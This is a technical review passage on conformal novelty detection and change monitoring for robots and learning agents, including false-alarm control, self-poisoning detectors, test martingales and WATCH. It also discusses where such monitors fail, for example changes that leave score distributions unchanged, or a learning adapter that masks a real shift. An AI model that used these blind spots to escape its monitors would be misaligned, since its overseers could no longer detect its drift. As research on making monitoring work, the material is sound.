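An operator may care more about what fraction of alarms are false than about what fraction of familiar states raise one. Methods for alarms that arrive one at a time limit the fraction of false alarms by setting each test's alarm level so that the sum of all levels so far, divided by the number of alarms so far, stays at or below the target. This is conservative because the sum includes tests on truly novel states, which cannot produce false alarms.

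*Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) lowers the estimated share of false alarms when labels arrive, by subtracting the levels used on points that turn out to be novel. Suppose 1,000 tests used levels that add up to 1.0 and raised ten alarms. The estimate is then 1.0/10, which exactly reaches a 10% target. If a person confirms that eight of the alarms were real, and those eight tests used a level of 0.02 each, the method subtracts 0.16 from the total. The estimate drops to 8.4%, which leaves room for higher alarm levels later. This works even if labels arrive late or only for alarms.

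The conformal version adds each state to the calibration set once someone confirms it is familiar. If familiar states are exchangeable, each new state's rank among its predecessors is independent of the earlier ranks, so the p-values are independent too. This removes the correlation that comes from sharing one calibration set. The method makes better use of labels, but it needs one immediately for every state. It also does not correct a shifted threshold, because a policy change breaks the exchangeability it relies on.

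*Online selective conformal inference* (Humbert, Gazin and colleagues, 2025) avoids that assumption by applying the adaptive rule only to alarms. Each false alarm raises the threshold, each confirmed alarm lowers it, and the share of false alarms approaches the target for any sequence of data. In an illustration with 20 images and a 10% target, the method raised eight alarms, one of them false, while three budget methods raised none.

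A run of false alarms can push the rule's threshold above every possible score. The alarm then never sounds again, so nobody supplies another label and the threshold never comes back down. The share of alarms that are false stays within its bound, but the robot has no working alarm. For this reason, Humbert and colleagues include a probability of failure in their guarantee for rules of this type. Occasional random checks would let the threshold recover.

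### When errors make the agent more careful

When adaptive conformal inference limits false alarms, each false alarm makes the detector less sensitive. Controllers that use the same method become more cautious after an error. Their errors are predictions that missed by more than the margin allowed, and each one widens the margin.

*Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) tests this on a simulated motorway. A model predicts how close the nearest car will be three steps ahead, and a safety margin is adjusted using the model's recent errors. When the predicted danger plus the margin passes a set limit, the car switches from a fast policy to a safe one. No separate labelling is needed, because three steps later the prediction can be compared with the actual distance.

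The guarantee assumes that the combined policy is "eventually safe", meaning that if the margin stays above some value for enough steps, the error rate over those steps falls below the target. For example, a robot that slows down should find its surroundings easier to predict. If the score has a known maximum, a margin that large always satisfies the condition, because no error can exceed it. For any smaller margin, whether the condition holds depends on the environment. It would fail if a robot stopped in a busy loading dock and the lorries were no easier to predict.

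The researchers trained the car at speeds of 20 to 30 metres per second, then raised the top speed. Each run ended at a collision or after 40 seconds. The third column shows results for a policy that received the margin as an input and learned how to use it.

| Allowed speeds (m/s) | Fast policy | Learned use of the margin | Switching to the safe policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 | 33.6 s at 29.0 m/s | 32.2 s at 29.4 m/s | 38.7 s at 24.2 m/s |
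| 20–40 | 19.4 s at 35.1 m/s | 25.0 s at 32.1 m/s | 37.8 s at 23.9 m/s |
| 20–50 | 13.3 s at 36.0 m/s | 20.1 s at 34.0 m/s | 34.9 s at 25.3 m/s |

Some of the gain comes from driving more slowly. But with the top speed at 40, the switching policy was also faster than the alternatives at equal safety, including one that switched on the prediction alone, so the margin helped too. The learned policy did worse than the simple switch, which suggests that training at normal speeds did little to teach it to use the margin. As with the arm that asks for help, someone still has to choose the limit at which the policy switches.

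The basic rule treats a near miss and a crash alike. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) replaces errₜ with errₜ × (1 + β × cost), where the cost runs from 0 for no harm to 1 for the worst. With a 10% target, γ = 0.01 and β = 4, a harmless prediction error lowers the level by 0.009, and one with a cost of 0.5 lowers it by 0.029. The controller then allows only actions whose predicted safety exceeds the new, wider margin.

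The earlier argument now applies to the weighted errors, so their long-run average cannot exceed 10%. If the controller always finds an action that respects the margin, harm can occur only when there is an error. In the long run, the average cost is therefore at most α/β, or 0.025, and at most 10% of steps are harmful. In the experiments, the frequency and average cost of violations were substantially lower than with the basic rule.

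The same weighting would be risky in a false-alarm rule. A false alarm that stopped the whole warehouse would count as a severe error and sharply lower the level, so the robot would be least likely to raise an alarm just after its most severe errors.

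## Can an agent tell a harmless change in its data from real novelty?

Reweighting raised the warehouse robot's threshold from 1.0 to 1.4 because the new policy spends half its time at the loading dock, where scores are high. That threshold is right if the designer has tested the reward at the dock. But if nobody has, and the dock visits in the old data went unexamined, a dock state that scores 1.3 should raise an alarm. It did under the old threshold but doesn't under the new one, and the share of dock states that raise no alarm has risen from 50% to 90%.

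The robot's scores and visits are the same in both cases, and only the designer's test record differs. A guarantee that at most 5% of familiar situations will raise an alarm is therefore incomplete until someone defines which situations count as familiar.

### What should count as familiar?

Researchers have not agreed on an answer. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reviews several competing definitions of an out-of-distribution situation. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the label "out-of-distribution" doesn't identify what changed, which could be the starting states, the sensors, the effects of actions or the reward.

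The warehouse has three plausible reference sets, and each gives a different 5% threshold. The last row assumes the designer tested the reward only in the aisles.

| Reference data | Threshold | Aisle states with an alarm | Dock states with an alarm | All steps of the new policy with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the old policy met | 1.0 | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| What the new policy meets | 1.4 | 0% | 10% | 5% |
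| What the designer examined | 0.95 | 5% | 55% | 30% |

One reason to calibrate the threshold on the old policy's data is that somebody accepted that policy as safe. The data also already exist, and an operator who has watched the robot for a year may want a warning about any departure from its habits. But the data record only where the robot went. They include places that nobody checked, and they make a place look novel merely because the old policy seldom visited it.

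Calibrating on the new policy's data keeps false alarms rare enough that people still respond to alarms. It also suits alarms for mechanical faults, because a worn brake stands out against the robot's current behaviour. But it treats anything the agent does often as normal. This is dangerous because training pushes an agent towards states where the reward is high, including states where it is high by mistake. If Alice's robot learned to use lava as a shortcut, calibrating on its data would make lava a familiar state.

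The examined situations are the only reference that ties the alarm to its purpose, protecting a designed reward. They also take the most work, because somebody has to record what was tested and decide which new states are of the same kind. The meaning of "5% of examined situations" also depends on how many examples of each kind the designer happened to include, a problem that a separate threshold for each kind avoids. This seems the best choice for a reward alarm, although the table shows that it would still miss 45% of the untested dock states with this particular score.

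### Detectors that extend their own reference data

An agent that learns for months will outgrow any fixed reference set, but updating the set with only the states that raised no alarm increases the false-alarm rate. Suppose that the warehouse robot follows its old policy and the designer replaces the calibration data every month with that month's silent states. Those states lack the top 5% of scores, so the next threshold is lower and the false-alarm rate becomes 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. By the tenth threshold, it is 40%. Keeping every state avoids this increase, but after a month on a lava field the detector would treat lava as familiar.

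*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) studies a similar loop in detectors for images, text and documents. One common design keeps a dictionary of suspected outliers and gives a higher score to anything that resembles them. It adds a fixed share of every new batch to the dictionary, choosing the most suspicious items. When a batch contains no outliers, the detector still adds familiar items that look slightly odd. Familiar items similar to these then score higher, and more of them enter the dictionary.

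Let ρ be the fraction of the dictionary that is wrong. Over 4.3 million additions, the chance that the next addition was wrong closely followed a straight line, a + bρ. The fraction settles where the two sides balance, at

ρ = a / (1 − b).

With a = 0.05 and b = 0.5, a tenth of the dictionary would end up wrong. The measured values were about 0.05 and 0.945, at which more than 90% would end up wrong.

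That is roughly what happened in streams where outliers came in bursts and made up at most 10% of the data. Over 90% of the dictionary was wrong, and the detector's AUROC was on average 0.163 lower than that of the same detector left frozen. AUROC is the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random familiar item, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A repeat with new random seeds gave a loss of 0.114. The damage was worst when outliers were rarest, as they are for a warehouse robot, because most batches then contained none. The false-alarm rate gave no useful warning, since it often fell towards zero as the detector stopped flagging almost anything. Detectors that instead grow a bank of familiar examples, which is closer to a growing calibration set, lost only 0.026.

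Never updating the threshold was not safe either. With a 10% target, a threshold set once from training data gave false alarms on 19.4% of familiar items, while one set on fresh familiar data gave them on 10.0%. Balachandran attributes the gap to drift between the training and test data. Part of it may have a simpler cause, since the score's scaling was fitted to the training data, and scores tend to be lower on the data used for fitting.

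The proposed repair tests every addition to the dictionary against a fixed reserve of familiar examples, using a fixed score. An item enters only if its conformal p-value against the reserve is below about 0.006, so on average fewer than one familiar item per batch of 64 is admitted, whatever the dictionary already contains. Past mistakes therefore don't affect future ones. In the main experiments, the wrong fraction never exceeded 11.1%, and false alarms averaged 5.6% against the 10% target.

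The repaired dictionary was safe, but alarms based on it added nothing to detection. The detector would have caught more outliers by using its whole false-alarm allowance on the frozen score, so a designer could reasonably skip the dictionary and keep only the reserve. The guarantee also assumes that newly encountered familiar situations are exchangeable with the reserve, and a policy change breaks that assumption.

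### Two worlds with the same data

The reserve therefore needs updating after a policy change, but without human labels there is a limit to how well any method can update it. Balachandran proves this by comparing two worlds. For a 10% false-alarm target, the tail is the highest-scoring 10% of familiar situations.

- In the drifted world there are no outliers, but tail situations have become more common. Of all situations, 95% follow the old distribution and 5% are extra draws from the tail.
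- In the contaminated world, familiar situations are as they were and make up 95% of the data. The other 5% are real outliers whose scores are spread exactly like the tail's.

The scores have the same distribution in both worlds, so a method without labels must set its threshold in the same way. In each world, the tail contains 0.95 × 10% + 5% = 14.5% of the data. In the drifted world all of these situations are familiar, so the method may flag only 10% of the data, which is 69% of the tail. In the contaminated world every outlier is in the tail, so the same threshold catches only 69% of them. With labels, the designer could have kept the old threshold there and caught them all. In general, for a false-alarm target α and an outlier share π, the detection rate can be at most

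α / (π + α(1 − π)).

At α = 0.10, this ceiling is 92% when 1% of the data are outliers, 69% at 5% and 53% at 10%.

The ceiling applies to outliers that score just like unusual familiar situations. If lava scores far above anything at the dock, a method without labels can catch all of it. Balachandran's method sets the threshold from the new stream, after allowing for a share of outliers. It kept false alarms below 10% in all 1,695 tests where the old threshold had drifted, and it found a median of 67% of the outliers that a threshold set with labels would have found. That is close to the 69% ceiling, but the outliers in those tests were not the worst case, so this doesn't show that the method is near the best possible.

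The untested dock poses the same problem with different numbers. One robot might spend half its time at a tested dock. Another might follow the old policy for five-ninths of the time and spend the rest in an unexamined building where scores are spread like the dock's. Both robots would produce the same spread of scores.

An agent's designer knows when the policy changed, which the scores alone don't show, and can run the old policy again for a while. If the high scores disappear, the new policy caused them, and if they persist, something in the building has changed. This test can't show whether anybody has checked the reward in the places the new policy takes the agent.

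### Betting that the data have changed

A designer can also test the whole stream for change instead of judging one state at a time. A conformal test martingale tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who bets that the data are not exchangeable. The gambler starts with 1 unit. Before seeing each new p-value p, the gambler chooses a payoff that averages 1 over p from 0 to 1, such as 1.5 − p, which pays more when p is small. After seeing p, the gambler multiplies their money by the payoff.

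If the data are exchangeable, and each new score is ranked among all the earlier ones with ties broken at random, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. No betting strategy can then make money on average. Ville's inequality turns this into a guarantee:

P(the money ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c.

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching c. The game is fair, so the gambler's average money is still 1. If the gambler reached c with probability greater than 1/c, the average would be above 1. An alarm that sounds when the money reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever sounding falsely, however long the stream.

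In the warehouse, the switch to half-time dock work makes small p-values more common. A gambler who always bets 1.5 − p would grow their money by about 10% per check and reach 20 times their starting amount after about 30 independent checks. If the checks have to be 20 minutes apart to be nearly independent, that takes about ten hours.

A gambler who bets too early does much worse. With exchangeable data the same bet typically loses about 4.5% of the gambler's money per check, so after 1,000 checks before the change almost none is left, and reaching 20 after the change takes about 480 checks. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) finds that standard detectors of this type can have detection delays that grow in proportion to the time before the change, and proposes better ones for independent data. In the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, an older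 remedy, a new gambler starts at every step, and an alarm is raised when the gamblers' combined money reaches c. This gives a weaker guarantee, that the average wait for a false alarm is at least c steps.

Neither kind of alarm shows that anything is novel. The gambler above got rich because the robot went to the dock more often, which is harmless if the designer tested the reward there. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) tests the same kind of change on ordinary data sets by altering the proportions of familiar items. The share of outliers stayed normal although the distribution had clearly moved. This suggests running two monitors together, one with a separate threshold for each zone and one in which a gambler bets on the pooled scores. If only the time at the dock changes, the first keeps its 5% false-alarm rate while the gambler still gets rich. If the alarm rate and the gambler's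 winnings both rise, something other than the mix of zones has probably changed.

No such test can detect a change that leaves the distribution of scores as it was. *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026) proves that the p-values then stay evenly spread, so no betting strategy can gather evidence of the change. A patch of lava that scores like an aisle floor would be an example of such a change. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) constructs a very large one, even for a score built from the true probability of each outcome. Monitoring only the inputs also misses changes in the correct labels when the inputs stay the same, however much accuracy the model loses. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) demonstrates this with a monitor for models that predict from tables of data.

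### Adapting to some changes and raising alarms on others

In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) try to separate harmless shifts from harmful ones by adding weights to the bets. In their example, a hospital model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from a patient's age. If the hospital starts to treat more young adults, whom the model already handles well, it doesn't need an alarm. If it starts to treat much older patients than the model was trained on, or if a new microbe makes sepsis more common in children, the hospital should retrain the model.

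WATCH works in four steps.

1. One gambler bets on the model's prediction errors, using ordinary p-values.
2. Another bets on the inputs alone, using each input's distance from its nearest neighbours.
3. When the gambler on inputs has won enough, a classifier starts estimating likelihood ratios between the old and new inputs, and the p-values for the errors become weighted ones.
4. If the gambler on errors still gets rich, WATCH raises an alarm. If both gamblers have won, it blames inputs too far from the old data to correct for. If only the gambler on errors has won, it blames a change in the response to each input.

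On medical spending records, the researchers shifted the inputs after 500 of 3,000 test points in a way that did not make the prediction sets less reliable. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm, while the weighted one adapted without raising one. On small photographs, the ordinary martingale raised an alarm when the stream included slightly brightened images but was still more than half clean. WATCH raised no alarm at that level of brightening or at a middle level, but it did at the highest level, with 30% of the images still clean.

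For changes in the response, the researchers compared WATCH with methods that track the error rate directly. The table gives the average number of examples between the change and the alarm.

| Data set | WATCH, limit on ever raising a false alarm | Error tracking, same limit | WATCH, limit on average time to a false alarm | Error tracking, same limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
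| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was three to five times faster under the stricter limit and about equal or somewhat faster under the looser limit. Ordinary martingales were as fast as weighted martingales, so the weights improved the response to harmless shifts without slowing the detection of harmful ones.

WATCH would suit a robot whose score is a prediction error, because the next state, observed a moment later, serves as the label. If the robot did more dock work, WATCH would reweight, and a wet floor would trigger an alarm. But an untested dock would not trigger one, because WATCH takes the new inputs as its reference and tests only whether they still lead to the expected results.

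WATCH's guarantee also doesn't cover a robot's successive steps. In a corrected version of the paper, Prinster and colleagues add a condition they had overlooked. Each new observation may depend on which values came before, but not on their order. In their three-step example, the order matters and every p-value is individually correct, but a gambler still gains a twelfth on average whenever they bet. A robot breaks this condition because its next state depends on where it was a moment ago. WATCH's own experiments satisfy it because their data points are independent. Even with independent data, WATCH stops adding to its calibration set once it starts to adapt, and the p-values after that share a fixed set. Strictly, the guarantee then requires a calibration set so large that its scores match the true distribution.

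Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, reimplemented WATCH and ran it on simulated streams. The reimplementation detected an abrupt rule change within 34 to 51 examples. After calibration to avoid false alarms, it missed three of five changes on a subtler benchmark and raised alarms on two of five unchanged streams. These results come from one reimplementation, but they suggest that the estimated weights can become unstable.

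Oda's own monitor trains two classifiers to tell old data from recent data, one using only the inputs and the other using both inputs and responses. The first measures how far the inputs have moved, and the improvement from adding the responses measures how much the response to each input has changed. If that response is unchanged, the improvement is zero in theory, however far the inputs have moved.

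The two quantities add up to at most ln 2, or about 0.69, which is the information needed to settle whether a data point is old or recent. When the inputs alone almost settle this, the responses can add little, so a small second quantity is not evidence that the response stayed the same. Oda's monitor therefore has three outputs: a changed response, changed inputs, and "incomparable". In the warehouse, the move from 10% to 50% dock time accounts for only about 0.10 of the 0.69, which leaves plenty of room to detect a change in the floor's behaviour. If a new policy kept the robot entirely in a cold store that the old one never entered, the change in inputs would account for all 0.69. The correct output would then be "incomparable", which is the most like a novelty alarm because someone has to collect data.

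In 40 simulated runs, Oda's monitor raised no false alarms, missed no changes and identified the type of each one correctly, but it took 500 to 1,650 examples to react. Knowing the type saved labeling work, because when only the inputs had changed, a system that always retrained used 2,000 labels to raise its accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

### Monitoring an agent that keeps learning

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, tested what happens when a learning system and its monitor use the same errors. They froze three pretrained forecasting models and added to each a small adapter that kept learning corrections from its recent errors. A conformal test martingale monitored those errors, and each alarm it raised changed how the adapter learned.

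Each forecast covered the next 96 time steps, so two forecasts made one step apart share 95 of their 96 outcomes, and one surprising outcome raises 96 scores in a row. The researchers isolated this effect with simulated data in which nothing changed, using 60 runs of 20,000 steps and an alarm limit that at most three runs should cross. Two or three runs crossed it when every forecast had fresh outcomes, compared with 58 or 59 when outcomes overlapped. Keeping only forecasts 96 steps apart restored the guarantee when the score was fixed.

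Robot monitors such as FIPER compute each score by summing over the most recent steps, so their scores overlap in the same way. This overlap would invalidate a martingale that bets at every step.

Learning can cause false alarms even without overlap. In another simulation with no change, the adapter was still refining its estimate of the noise in the data when monitoring began. Its scores drifted slowly upwards, and the alarm sounded in all 60 runs. With that estimate held fixed, the alarm sounded in one to three runs. When the adapter learned for 2,000 or 5,000 steps before monitoring, the alarm never sounded.

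On five real data sets, including electricity use, traffic and weather, the alarm sounded in all 135 runs without any deliberate corruption. The frozen models' errors also crossed the limit, so the learner was not the only cause. Some of these alarms may have been justified, because real data change, so the simulations are better evidence that the guarantee fails. Han and colleagues also ran WATCH on 180 saved runs, and it crossed its limit in all of them. On three of the five data sets, the effective sample size of its weighted calibration data fell to about one point. The team chose WATCH's input features and settings themselves, so another configuration might do better.

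The adapter could also hide a real change. The researchers shifted all outcomes by a constant amount from partway through each run until its end. Excluding the weather data, the adapter's error score rose to between 1.6 and 5.5 times its usual level for the first 96 steps, then fell back to about normal or below. The frozen model's score stayed 14 to 17 times its usual level for at least 2,000 steps. A detector that checked every 96th score found the change within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs when it used the frozen model's errors, and in none when it used the adapter's. This favours having an agent keep a frozen copy of its original prediction model and compute the novelty score from that copy, even if it acts on a newer model.

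False alarms also did damage. In the tests where the adapter received outcomes immediately, its error grew out of control in 60 of 450 runs that used the full response to an alarm. Most of the harm came from a step that reset part of the adapter's memory, and only one run went out of control without it.

Even a correct alarm did not indicate what to do next, because it sounded for both corrupted feedback and lasting changes in the world, which needed different responses. The researchers responded to alarms from the frozen model's errors by either pausing the adapter's learning while still using it or switching to the frozen model. With corrupted feedback, switching cut the error to 0.67 times that of an adapter left to learn, while pausing raised it to 1.14 times. After a lasting change, switching raised the error to 6.7 times that of an adapter left to learn, and pausing raised it to 1.4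 times.
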